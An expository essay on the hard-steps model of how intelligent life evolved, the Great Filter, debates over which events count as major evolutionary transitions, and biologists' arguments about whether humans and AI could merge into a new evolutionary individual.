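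If intelligent observers typically took much less than ten billion years to evolve, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If they typically took about ten billion years, that would match the Sun's lifetime only by coincidence. Carter preferred to suppose that they typically take far longer. In that case, most suitable planets never produce observers, and on the few that do, observers probably appear late in the period before the star makes the planet uninhabitable.

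In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) uses dice to illustrate what makes a step "hard". Throwing two sixes in a row is easy with time for hundreds of throws, but hard with time for only a dozen.

Suppose a step has a constant and very small chance λ of happening in any year. The chance that it has happened by time *t* is roughly λ*t*. If two such steps must happen in order, the chance that both have happened by time *t* is roughly λ₁λ₂*t*²/2, because the second can't begin until the first is complete. For *n* steps, the chance is proportional to *t* to the power *n*.

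Among planets where all *n* steps are complete before the habitable period *T* ends, the chance that the last step had happened by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. The last step therefore happens at *nT*/(*n* + 1) on average, which leaves *T*/(*n* + 1) before the end. The average time elapsed is *n* times the average time remaining.

The same result applies to an angler who averages one salmon a year but happens to catch three in a single twelve-hour day. The catches could have come at any hour, and on average they divide the day into four equal parts, so the last comes three hours before the end. The average spacing would be the same if the angler averaged one salmon a decade, because the rates cancel out. This is the most important limitation of Carter's method, since it means the timing of the steps may suggest how many were hard but not how hard they were.

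Liquid water existed on Earth by about 4.4 billion years ago, so researchers often take that as the start of the habitable period. The result then depends on the time left:

| Billions of years left | Elapsed time divided by time left | Numbers of hard steps that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 1 to 3 |
| 1.9 | 2.3 | 1 to 8 |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 1 to 14 |

The last column shows the wide range of step counts that fit our arrival time. A number of steps "fits" if the model gives at least a 5 per cent chance of finishing as early as we did and at least a 5 per cent chance of finishing as late. Even with only a billion years left, a single hard step would put observers as late as us 19 per cent of the time. Our arrival is only one observation, so it can't determine *n* with any precision.

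Carter originally assumed that the Earth would remain habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, and proposed one or two hard steps. When the estimate of the time left fell to about a billion years, he raised the number to between four and eight. Graham and colleagues estimate that more time is left, which lowers the number to two or three. They add that having fewer hard steps doesn't make intelligent life common, since even one can be arbitrarily improbable.

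### Do the dates of earlier steps help?

The model also predicts the timing of the earlier steps. On average, *n* hard steps divide a habitable period of length *T* into *n* + 1 equal parts, so step *r* should come at *rT*/(*n* + 1). Carter's six candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. He puts the gaps between the later steps at 0.6 to 1.3 billion years and thinks the best fit is five hard steps on Earth, or six if life began on Mars and travelled here.

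Mills and colleagues reject the model but acknowledge that this regularity helps explain its appeal. They found that the gaps between the most popular candidates (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans) average 0.84 billion years, and that the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

The gaps are equal only on average, and in any one history randomly timed steps tend to bunch. If chance alone set four gaps, the longest would average about twice the mean and the shortest about a quarter of it. A shortest gap of more than half a billion years, as in the actual record, would occur in fewer than one history in ten. The record is therefore somewhat more regular than the model predicts. But researchers chose the candidate steps after seeing their dates, and some required even spacing, so the regularity is weak evidence for or against the model.

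The date of the first step could matter more. With 1.86 billion years left and two hard steps, Graham and colleagues calculate that life would be surprisingly early if it began within 79 million years of the Earth becoming habitable. The origin of life would then probably not be one of the hard steps. With one billion years left and five hard steps, even a start within 36 million years would not be surprising enough to rule out the origin of life as a hard step by the same test. Present evidence allows a delay of anywhere from almost zero to 800 million years before life began.

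In *The timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how long four transitions would usually take: the origin of life, the eukaryotic cell, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They left out animal bodies because multicellular life has evolved many times. They began with prior probabilities meant to favour no particular rate, updated them with dates from the fossil record, and concluded that the expected times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

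The dates of past transitions can't establish that the expected waits were "many orders of magnitude" too long. Once a step is expected to take much longer than the planet has, the rates cancel, and the dates look the same whether the typical wait is a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion. The fossil record can therefore count against fast rates but can't distinguish among very slow ones. Estimates of how slow the rates are then depend mostly on the prior, so someone who began by thinking extremely slow rates unlikely would still think so after seeing the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that very conservative priors would reverse their conclusion, as would evidence for earlier or repeated transitions, or a model that could explain the long delays without rare chance events.

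### Did the windows open late?

In the model of Mills and colleagues, a species like ours could hardly have lasted, let alone smelted metal, before about 400 million years ago, when air with enough oxygen became dependable. The highest permanent human settlements suggest that people need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Carter, by contrast, assumed that evolution could have produced people at any time in the Earth's history if the right accidents had occurred.

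Whether we live early or late depends on when the window for life like ours opened. If breathable air has existed for 0.4 billion years and will last another billion, we are early in that window. Carter's own formula then gives only 0.4 hard steps since it opened, which largely removes the coincidence that started the argument.

Oxygen explains some of the earlier dates less well. Eukaryotes probably needed no more than 0.4 per cent of today's oxygen level, and perhaps far less. That much was available from the Great Oxidation Event or even earlier, but nobody is sure how long eukaryotes then took to appear. Sandin and colleagues date the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes to within several hundred million years of the event. Mills and colleagues consider the timing unresolved, and the oldest fossils that clearly belong to the living group are only a little over a billion years old.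 The first animals may have needed 0.1 to 1 per cent of today's oxygen level. By some estimates, the air had that much hundreds of millions of years before they appeared, in which case something else delayed them. Life and photosynthesis both originated before there was oxygen, so Mills and colleagues suggest other possible barriers to them, such as meteorite impacts, hot seas and a shortage of dry land. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

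A defender of hard steps can ask why oxygen rose. If the rise depended on an unlikely event, the late window only shifts the improbability to the rise of oxygen. Carter knew of the oxygen objection and treated the gas as a by-product of sexual reproduction, one of his proposed hard steps. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis was producing oxygen, its build-up may have been only a matter of time. Estimates of that time range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years. But they accept that a planet with a different mass or composition might never build up oxygen, and that the rise could itself have been a geological hard step.

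The other argument for hard steps is that the candidate steps seem to have happened only once. If eukaryotes were easy to produce, we might expect them to have evolved several times. Mills and colleagues describe three ways a fairly probable event could look unique.

Other examples may have vanished. The ancestor of plants and most algae took in a photosynthesising bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing independently, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know it had done so. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations are significantly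 more likely than repeated ones to be older than 540 million years, as one would expect if evidence of older repeats has been lost.

The first group to succeed may also prevent a second from doing so. It can use up the available resources before a newcomer has time to improve, or destroy the conditions its own origin required. For example, life filled the air with oxygen, which would now disrupt the chemistry from which life began. Humans may also have shut out other hominins, although researchers dispute how much we contributed to their extinction.

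These explanations weaken the inference from "it happened once" to "it was improbable", but they don't show that any of the steps was easy. Lost lineages are a convenient explanation because nobody can produce them, and the biologists Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle have called the idea that modern eukaryotes drove their near relatives extinct "ecologically naive". At present the late opening of the oxygen window is the stronger part of Mills and colleagues' case. It gives a good reason why people could not have come much earlier, which makes our lateness poor evidence for hard steps, though such steps may still exist.

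### What evidence would decide

The two accounts lead to different predictions about other planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare even on planets much like the Earth. If life is easy but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, astronomers should find many planets whose air resembles the early Earth's but hardly any with abundant oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common, with older planets having it and young ones lacking it.

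Searching a few planets for oxygen would not be enough, because most planets with life might have no detectable oxygen when observed. Ozaki and Reinhard estimate that an observer using visible light could easily detect the Earth's oxygen for only about 1.5 to 2 billion of its 7.4 billion habitable years, or 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Detecting oxygen would also not show whether a planet has eukaryotes, animals or intelligent life. Testing the last steps would require looking for signs of technology.

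Some useful evidence could come from Earth and Mars. Life on Mars would show that life starts easily, but only if it originated separately, because meteorites could have carried microbes between the planets. Fossils or genes from a second, independent line of eukaryote-like cells would remove one of the most popular candidates for an unlikely step in evolution. Laboratory work on how much oxygen the first animals needed, together with better measurements of ancient air, could show whether oxygen reached that level just before they appeared or long before.

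### The Great Filter

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson drew a related argument from the apparent emptiness of the sky. Even slow spacecraft could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is roughly a hundred times older. If spreading civilisations were common, one should have arrived by now. Hanson proposed that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that fills its galaxy must be extremely unlikely, and he called this the *Great Filter*. He listed nine steps, of which eight are in our past and the ninth is the spread through the galaxy.

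Where the filter lies matters more to us than whether it exists. If it lies behind us, we have been lucky and may be the first in our galaxy to get this far. If it lies ahead, many civilisations reach our stage and something stops nearly all of them. On this reasoning, independent life on Mars would be bad news, because it would make one of the early steps look easier and the later ones look harder.

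Mills and colleagues point out that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, since they have examined so little of the sky. A lack of signals is also weaker evidence than a lack of visitors. Visitors might stay away because civilisations survive but rarely choose to expand, or find interstellar travel too difficult, so a filter ahead of us need not be a catastrophe. Even if the steps behind us were easy, as Mills and colleagues suspect, it doesn't follow that we are doomed, because the argument also assumes that some civilisation would have reached us.

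### Early for the universe

The hard-steps model explained why we appeared late in the life of the Earth, but when applied to the whole universe, it makes our arrival look strangely early. Most stars are red dwarfs, which are much smaller and dimmer than the Sun. They burn their fuel so slowly that none has run out yet, and the smallest can last for trillions of years.

A planet that stayed habitable for six trillion years would have a thousand times as long as the Earth to complete each hard step. With one hard step, the planet's chance of producing observers would be about a thousand times greater than the Earth's, and with three, about a billion times greater, as long as the chances remained small. Nearly all observers should then live around small stars in the distant future, but we live around a fairly large one, less than 14 billion years after the Big Bang.

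In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) combined this power law with estimates of when stars form and how long planets last. They calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues argue that we appeared early because later civilisations will have no room to arise. Some civilisations, which they call "loud", expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Once loud civilisations have filled the universe, no others can evolve independently, however long the red dwarfs continue to shine. Our date is ordinary among the civilisations that arise before then. We see no loud civilisations because they expand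 at a large fraction of the speed of light, so their light reaches us only a little before they do. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we might meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

Hanson and colleagues conclude a great deal from limited evidence, namely our date and an empty sky. They set the rate at which loud civilisations appear by assuming that our date is typical for such civilisations, so the model is consistent with our earliness but doesn't predict it. The model also requires some civilisations to expand at enormous speed for billions of years, which nobody has observed.

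Planets around red dwarfs may be unable to support intelligent life, which could resolve the puzzle. A planet must orbit very close to a red dwarf to be warm enough for liquid water, where flares may strip away its air. Young red dwarfs are also much brighter than they later become, so the planet could lose its oceans before life begins. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that such planets are uninhabitable or do not support intelligent life. If they are right, the trillions of years that red dwarfs last are mostly irrelevant. We would still be early under Hanson and colleagues' model if there were three or more hard steps, but Graham and colleagues' estimate of the biosphere's lifespan implies about 2.4, and the uncertainty easily includes one or two.

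If Mills and colleagues are right, the power law may not apply. Observers would appear once their planet's atmosphere could support them, and trillions of extra years would not raise their chances as much as the power law implies. Long-lived planets could still produce many more observers than short-lived ones if new intelligent species kept evolving on them, so the puzzle would be smaller but might not go away.

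The puzzle also requires a reference class that includes observers who do not exist yet and may never exist. If we compare ourselves only with observers who have lived so far, our date is not odd. We could also simply be early, since some observers have to be early.

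## Which events in the history of life count as major transitions?

Hard steps are defined by how improbable they were, but biologists usually identify major transitions by what changed. Most begin with a list that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Their view of complexity was close to Gould's. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) saw no reason in theory or evidence to expect lineages to become more complex over time. They suggested that the lineages that have become more complex did so through a few changes in how organisms store information and pass it on, and they listed eight such changes.

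| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replicating molecules | Groups of such molecules in compartments |
| 2 | Separate genes | Chromosomes |
| 3 | RNA as both gene and catalyst | DNA genes and protein catalysts |
| 4 | Bacteria and archaea | Cells with a nucleus |
| 5 | Asexual populations | Sexual populations |
| 6 | Single-celled eukaryotes | Animals, plants and fungi |
| 7 | Solitary animals | Colonies, such as those of ants |
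| 8 | Primate societies | Human societies with language |

Three features recur in the list, although Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, stresses that nobody ever claimed every transition had all three. One is a loss of independence, in which things that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only inside something larger, as genes do in a chromosome.

Another is division of labour. Many biologists think that RNA once both stored genes and sped up chemical reactions. RNA with more kinds of letter would have been a better catalyst, but cells would have copied it less accurately. This trade-off doesn't apply to proteins, because cells build them from instructions instead of copying them. Proteins could therefore have about twenty kinds of building block, while genes still had four.

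The remaining feature is a new way of passing on information. Systems for doing this tend to begin with *limited heredity*, where they can transmit only a few types. Some later reach *unlimited heredity*, where the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that will ever live. A stretch of DNA a hundred letters long has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

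Competition inside a new unit can destroy it. In an early cell whose genes were not linked together, a gene that replicated faster than the rest would spread within the cell even if the cell grew badly as a result. Szathmáry's model shows how selection between such cells can limit this. When a cell divides, chance gives some daughters a better balance of genes than others, and the balanced ones grow and divide faster.

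Chromosomes help further because linked genes replicate together and a dividing cell no longer loses some of them by accident. If a cell has five copies of each of ten unlinked essential genes and shares them out at random between two daughters, each daughter has a one in 32 chance of missing any given gene, and about 27 per cent of daughters lack at least one. With fifty essential genes, about 80 per cent do.

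### How two cells became one

The origin of the eukaryotic cell shows how a transition can proceed. Szathmáry divides transitions into three phases, in which a larger unit forms, becomes stable and then evolves further. Here the larger unit formed when a bacterium began living inside another cell, probably an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most eukaryotic cells with energy.

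Biologists disagree about how the bacterium got inside its host. On one account, the host could already engulf its prey, and a bacterium it engulfed survived. Archaea have an internal skeleton and some can fuse with one another, so a host of this kind is plausible. On the other account, engulfing came later because it needed complicated machinery, which a cell without mitochondria would not have had enough energy for.

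Szathmáry accepts that mitochondria may well have been necessary for the very large genomes of later eukaryotes, but says the energy argument doesn't show that they were necessary at the start. The largest bacterial genomes overlap with the smallest eukaryotic ones, at around 10,000 genes, so a cell without mitochondria could have had enough genes to begin with. Biologists also know of no archaeon with bacteria living inside it, which is a difficulty for the view that the bacterium entered without being engulfed. In favour of mitochondria coming early, every living eukaryote that biologists once thought had never had mitochondria turned out to have them or to have lost them. Family trees have not settled the order, and Szathmáry thought the whole picture more obscure in 2015 than it had been twenty years earlier.

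The partners then became unable to live apart. Their reproduction became synchronised, which limited how much one could multiply at the other's expense. Selection on the cell as a whole removed many of the bacterium's genes.

After the bacterium and its host combined, pieces of DNA called introns, which interrupt genes, probably spread from the bacterium into the host's chromosomes. A cell must cut the introns out of its RNA copies before using them to make proteins. In bacteria, protein-making starts while the RNA copy is still growing, which leaves no time to remove introns. The nucleus separates protein-making from RNA copying, so cells with a nucleus could use genes that contain introns. Szathmáry thinks sexual recombination must also have started early, because introns would have had trouble spreading through an asexual population.

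This case has all three features. The bacterium lost its independence, the partners divided the work, and the cell came to inherit two cooperating genomes.

### Two ideas in one list

Other items on the list have less in common with it. The biologist David Queller remarked in 1997 that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had in effect written two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. The eukaryotic cell belongs in both, but the replacement of RNA by DNA belongs mainly in the first.

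McShea and Simpson (2011) began *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution* with Mark Twain's joke that if the Eiffel Tower represented the history of the world, people would suppose it had been built for the skin of paint on top. They complained that "major transition" had come to cover almost any event an author considered important.

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution: A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha proposes counting only events in which a higher-level unit evolved out of units that had lived freely. Biologists call these *transitions in individuality*. The rule removes three of the eight items: DNA and the genetic code, sex, and human language. Okasha argues that the remaining events are similar enough for a general theory to be possible, and that under this rule nobody has to decide what counts as a new "way" of transmitting information.

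Natural selection must be able to act on the new unit as a whole. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, uses honeybees to explain this. Colonies differ from one another, and they produce new colonies that resemble them. Selection can therefore favour some colonies over others, just as it favours some bees over others. It can't act this way on a crowd at a railway station, which has members and a rough boundary but doesn't produce new crowds that resemble it.

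Queller also distinguished two ways such units form. In a *fraternal* transition, similar units join or stay together, as when a cell's daughters remain attached after it divides and form a body. They may benefit at first from being larger, and later they specialise. Because they are close relatives, some can give up reproducing. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes.

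In an *egalitarian* transition, units of different kinds join and contribute different abilities, as in the eukaryotic cell or a lichen. Neither partner can give up reproducing, since a fungus can't produce the alga it lives with. Kinship doesn't prevent conflict between them, so the union depends on both getting a fair share of reproduction.

Rainey describes an experiment that shows how selection on whole groups can keep unlike partners together. Sixty small wells each started with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which looked yellow when mixed. Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 of the wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest wells, both kinds survived. The researchers kept the groups separate and started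 each new round themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the same thing would happen in nature. Rainey suggests that reeds in a pond could play a similar role by giving mats of bacteria separate places to grow, and that society could do so for partnerships between people and AI.

Few events count as major transitions under the narrower idea. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* lists four uncontroversial cases: the first cells, the eukaryotic cell, multicellular bodies, and *eusocial* colonies, in which some members reproduce and others help them.

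Szathmáry defends the mixed definition because new units often need new kinds of inheritance before they can fully integrate. When a liver cell divides, for example, it must pass on the information that its daughters are to be liver cells, although every cell in the body has the same genes. Insect colonies similarly need signals to act together.

He also argues that the genetic code was a union of unlike units. Suppose two lineages of early cells used partly different sets of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. If the two sets came together in one cell, amino acids from each would get into the proteins that the other needed to work, so neither set could work alone any longer.

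This story about the code is speculative, but new units and new forms of inheritance are linked, which explains why the two kinds of change often occur together. They are still different kinds of change, so anyone asking whether a new event is a "major transition" has to say which kind they mean.

### Why human society passes one test and fails the other

The eighth item shows the difference most clearly. Language easily passes the information test because the number of possible sentences has no practical limit, whereas a monkey has only a small stock of alarm calls. Language therefore has unlimited heredity in the same sense as DNA. Szathmáry argues that it allowed culture to accumulate without end and let unrelated people negotiate who will do which job, which no other animals do.

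Human groups don't pass the individuality test the way an ant colony does. A worker ant gets its genes into the next generation almost entirely through the colony's reproduction. People have their own children and can leave the group they were born into and raise them elsewhere. Szathmáry says that human groups are too short-lived for a major transition in the purely biological sense.

McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, gives a fuller case against it:

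- **Boundaries.** Selection needs distinct things to act on, and human groups overlap. One person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, each with different members. A cell belongs to one body.
- **Reproduction.** A society can do well by lasting or by growing, as a spreading clump of aspen does. McShea thinks that only selection among entities that reproduce builds complex adaptations, and societies seldom produce daughter societies.
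- **Specialisation.** Human workers specialise mainly in what they do, and they can often change jobs. In highly integrated units, the parts have different bodies and can't change back.
- **Lost parts.** Members of a larger unit tend to become simpler. Mitochondria have lost genes, and the cells in our bodies have fewer internal parts than free-living single cells. There is little evidence that people have lost parts in this way.

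McShea offers these as reasons for doubt and doesn't claim to have proved that no transition occurred. He admits that his argument about boundaries rests on impressions. Researchers could count the connections within and between human groups and compare them with those among cells, but he knows of no suitable data. Small foraging bands may have had clearer boundaries than modern suburbs.

Szathmáry answers that the human case qualifies in a different sense. Women live long after they stop having children, and grandmothers who help raise grandchildren are a little like a non-reproducing caste. Groups also compete through their customs. A group with useful customs may grow, and its neighbours may copy them, so a custom can spread even though the group has no "offspring". He compares this to bacteria passing genes to cells that are not their descendants.

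But copying between groups is a weak reason for calling a group an individual. A custom that spreads freely can outlast the group it started in, whereas a mitochondrion dies with its cell. The evidence supports treating the human transition as a major change in inheritance, but it is doubtful that the transition produced a new kind of individual. Some biologists suggest that humans have stalled partway through a transition. Okasha warns that this assumes humans were heading towards a further stage, when partial cooperation may be stable.

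### Szathmáry's revised list

Szathmáry's 2015 revision lists seven transitions. He combined the first two of the original eight, treating chromosomes as a later phase in the origin of cells. He kept the genetic code, which he grouped with the origin of bacteria-like cells, along with the eukaryotic cell, multicellular bodies, animal societies and human societies with language.

Szathmáry no longer counts sex as a separate major transition and now treats it as part of the origin of the eukaryotic cell. Sex had qualified because two individuals must reproduce together where one could previously reproduce alone. But mating pairs do not give birth to mating pairs, and they have never become the parts of anything larger.

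The new item is the plastid, the part of a plant or algal cell that carries out photosynthesis. Like the mitochondrion, it descends from a bacterium that another cell took in. Some eukaryotes later acquired plastids by engulfing other eukaryotes that already had them. Nothing similar seems to have happened with mitochondria.

The revision also introduces *limited transitions*, which have the usual features but have not led to a large branch of new species. Examples include lichens and *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired photosynthesis independently. A limited transition can therefore happen in much the same way as a major one, and the two differ only in whether many new species evolve afterward.

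### Lists based on energy, the planet and the brain

Photosynthesis appears on neither version of the list, except through plastids, which inherited it from bacteria. In *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*, Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021) find this odd, since photosynthesis transformed the whole living world. They also point out that single-celled eukaryotes had no such effect for about a billion years after they appeared. The eukaryotic cell made animals and forests possible, but it needed other changes, such as more oxygen, before it had much effect. A list of changes to organisms will therefore differ from a list of changes to ecosystems.

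The biologist Olivia Judson divides the history of life into five stages by source of energy, as described in Freie Universität Berlin's *Evolution on Earth Took Place in 5 Stages* (2017). The earliest organisms probably lived on chemical energy from rocks and water, and later ones evolved to use sunlight. Once oxygen had built up in the air, organisms could get more energy from their food. Flesh became a major source about 550 million years ago, when mobile animals began to eat other organisms. Fire became possible only about 420 million years ago, when there were land plants to burn, and human ancestors began to use it perhaps a million years ago.

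Each energy source also altered the planet. Oxygen produced the ozone layer and many new minerals. Prey evolved protective shells, which in some places piled up to form chalk cliffs. Judson counts furnaces, engines and artificial fertiliser as part of the fire stage, which began with cooking, so the industrial age is a late phase of that stage.

Lenton and Watson (2013), in *Revolutions that made the earth*, look for biological innovations that had near-catastrophic consequences for the whole planet. Mills and colleagues credit them with four candidate hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell and *Homo sapiens*. Lenton, Pichler and Weisz (2016), in *Revolutions in energy input and material cycling in Earth history*, focus more strictly on energy. They pick photosynthesis that released no oxygen, the later oxygen-producing kind, and the spread of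 plants onto land. For human history they add fire, farming and industry.

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, deal only with nervous systems. They distrust lists of mental abilities, partly because the abilities chosen tend to be the ones that make humans look special. Such lists also face a dilemma. If an ability was useful when it first appeared, ordinary selection explains it and there is no need to talk of transitions. If its benefits came only later, they can't explain why it evolved. Barron and colleagues look instead for changes in the way information flows through a nervous system, which selection could have favoured for speed or reliability and which then made new abilities possible. They find five:

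- **Decentralised.** In hydras and jellyfish, a net of nerves links sensing to movement locally, with no brain.
- **Centralised.** In flatworms and roundworms, signals run from the senses through a brain to the body. Sense organs can then work together, and the animal can learn from combinations of signals.
- **Recurrent.** In insects, signals also loop back. A signal can stay active after its cause has gone, so the insect can connect events separated in time.
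- **Laminated.** In vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, several looping systems work on the same information side by side. One can select a goal while another adjusts the movement.
- **Reflective.** The human brain can also represent and change its own flow of control.

This list is more principled than a list of admired abilities, but it still ends with humans. The laminated type also occurs in two groups that developed complex brains independently, so it is a design that evolved more than once rather than a single event.

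| Event | Szathmáry's 2015 list | Individuality only | Judson | Lenton and Watson's four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life or of cells | Yes | Yes | Yes, using chemical energy | Yes |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | No | No | Yes, as the source of oxygen | Yes |
| Eukaryotic cell | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate stage | Yes |
| Animals | Yes, among multicellular life | Yes, among multicellular life | Yes, for eating flesh | No |
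| Insect colonies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Humans | Yes, for language | Doubtful | Yes, for fire | Yes |

Only the start of life is in every column, though the lists describe it differently. Barron and colleagues' list begins with animals, so no event could be on both that list and all the others. The eukaryotic cell is in almost every column, but Judson gives it no stage of its own because it did not bring in a new source of energy. It is also in two other lists that *Early evolution without a tree of life* presents alongside the 1995 list: Nick Lane's ten great inventions (among them sight and death) and Eugene Koonin's six transitions. Insect colonies qualify almost entirely because of the individuality test, and photosynthesis qualifies only if the criteria include energy or effects on the planet.

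Most lists of major transitions include humans, but for different reasons, such as language, fire or a brain that can change its own workings. These need not have appeared together, so writers who agree that humans made a major transition may disagree about what it was and when it happened.

A transition still under way would be harder to classify. Szathmáry thinks biologists could recognise one if units that used to reproduce separately were joining, gaining something from the combination and developing a new kind of inheritance. But nobody could tell yet whether it would be major or limited. Someone who saw the first cell with a mitochondrion and the first *Paulinella* with its plastid could not have known for certain which one's descendants would include plants and animals.

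## Would artificial intelligence be another major transition?

People who call artificial intelligence a possible major transition mean different things. Some expect people and AI systems to merge into a larger unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Others expect AI systems to reproduce and evolve separately, perhaps displacing people. A few see AI as the latest in a series of partnerships that began with farming.

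Each claim has to meet a different standard. A merger of humans and AI would be a transition in individuality, so it requires a new unit that reproduces. AI that evolves separately would need a new form of inheritance to count as a transition, but not a merger. The comparison with farming works only under a looser definition of a transition than either of these.

### Merging people with their machines

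Rainey doubts that people will ever combine into anything like a beehive. He imagines a state that assigns everyone to a group, lets them have children only within it, forbids them to leave, and splits successful groups in two. Selection would then act on the groups. But each new group would be a mixture of people and might not resemble its parent. Individuals would also gain by breaking the rules, so someone outside the groups would have to enforce them forever. Rainey thinks a union between people and AI would be much easier to arrange, because people already have children and AI can simply be copied.

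Any explanation of how a new unit arises risks being circular, because selection on whole units could improve the way they reproduce but can't start until they reproduce in some way. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can make the units reproduce at first, which he calls *ecological scaffolding*.

In the experiment with red and green bacteria, a plastic plate and the researchers' transfers of cells provided the scaffolding. The cells could not reproduce as a pair, but both colours survived 35 cycles in which the researchers chose the yellowest communities.

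Offspring communities did not reliably resemble their parents, because each grew from samples of only about 100 cells. Such a sample from an even mixture can easily contain 42 or 58 red cells, and the faster growth of the green cells then shifts the balance further. Rainey imagines that only one offspring community in ten closely resembles its parent, until a mutant red cell appears whose interaction with green cells raises the share to half. Communities with the mutant would soon fill the plate. Such interactions evolve in computer models, and offspring still resemble their parents after the modellers remove the scaffolding, but the experiment did not show this.

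For people, Rainey replaces the plate with a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy what is on their devices onto a new one for each child. Pairs of person and device would then vary, and their offspring pairs would resemble them in both person and device. If the differences affected how many children people had, selection would act on the pair. The device would depend on its owner from the start. Rainey expects owners to become dependent on their devices too, after which the partnership would no longer need the law.

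He thinks the arrangement would probably work best if children inherited the contents of only one parent's device, as they inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, because two sets could conflict. He also worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what parents passed on.

An obvious objection is that hammers also affect their owners' chances of survival and change in design over generations. Rainey accepts much of the comparison but replies that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas an AI system learns from a person and influences them in return, so the two can adapt to each other quickly.

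That explains why dependence might grow fast, but it doesn't solve the problem of inheritance. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and accounts, but most of an AI assistant's abilities come from a model that millions of people use and that the developer regularly replaces. A child's assistant may therefore have more in common with the neighbours' than with the one the child's parents grew up with. Selection between families can't favour one family's AI over another's if they are nearly the same.

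Human generations are also slow. The bacteria went through 35 cycles in 70 days, but 35 human generations would take about 900 years. Rainey calls these transitions "imminently realizable", and a government could pass such a law soon, but selection on the resulting pairs would take far longer.

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, argue more broadly that people and AI could become a single evolutionary unit as they depend more on each other. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs they see. AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave, and they increasingly rely on it to remember things and make decisions. Rainey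 and Hochberg imagine a future in which people supply the energy and reproduce, while AI handles the information.

These signs are evidence of dependence, but dependence is not enough for a transition in individuality. City-dwellers depend on sewers, but nobody thinks selection acts on a person and a sewer as one unit. People and AI would also have to reproduce together. Even then, they might not share a mind. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to be a cognitive individual.

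### A partner that people made themselves

The eukaryotic cell formed from two lineages that had long been separate, but humans made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey asks whether a new individual can also form when one of its parts originates within the lineage. He calls this an *autogenic* transition.

Cancer shows that a lineage's own products can at least become independent of it. Tumours begin as cells of an animal's body, and most die with that animal. A few kinds, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, spread from one animal to another and have evolved as separate lineages for many generations.

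Transmissible cancers remain harmful to their hosts, so they don't show how such a lineage could become part of a larger individual. Rainey turns to experiments with microbes for that. Under the right conditions, mutant cells that exploited simple groups of other cells could help those groups reproduce, much as eggs or spores do.

Rainey distinguishes AI that reproduces from AI that merely persists. Developers retrain today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and carry improvements into later versions. The models therefore change without having offspring. They may affect which people do well, but Rainey does not think this makes a person and a model one individual.

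A new individual could form if AI systems reproduced independently and then became tied to human partners, as the ancestors of mitochondria became tied to their host. It could also form if children inherited AI from their parents, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. He doesn't predict that either will happen (Max Planck Society, *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, 2026).

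Businesses may be better candidates than families. They vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. Rainey suggests this could change if a company put its routines, knowledge and training methods into an AI system that could be copied to a new site, where it would recruit staff. The new business would resemble its parent, and the market would favour businesses that copied themselves reliably. Staff would tend to keep their jobs if they did what the system required.

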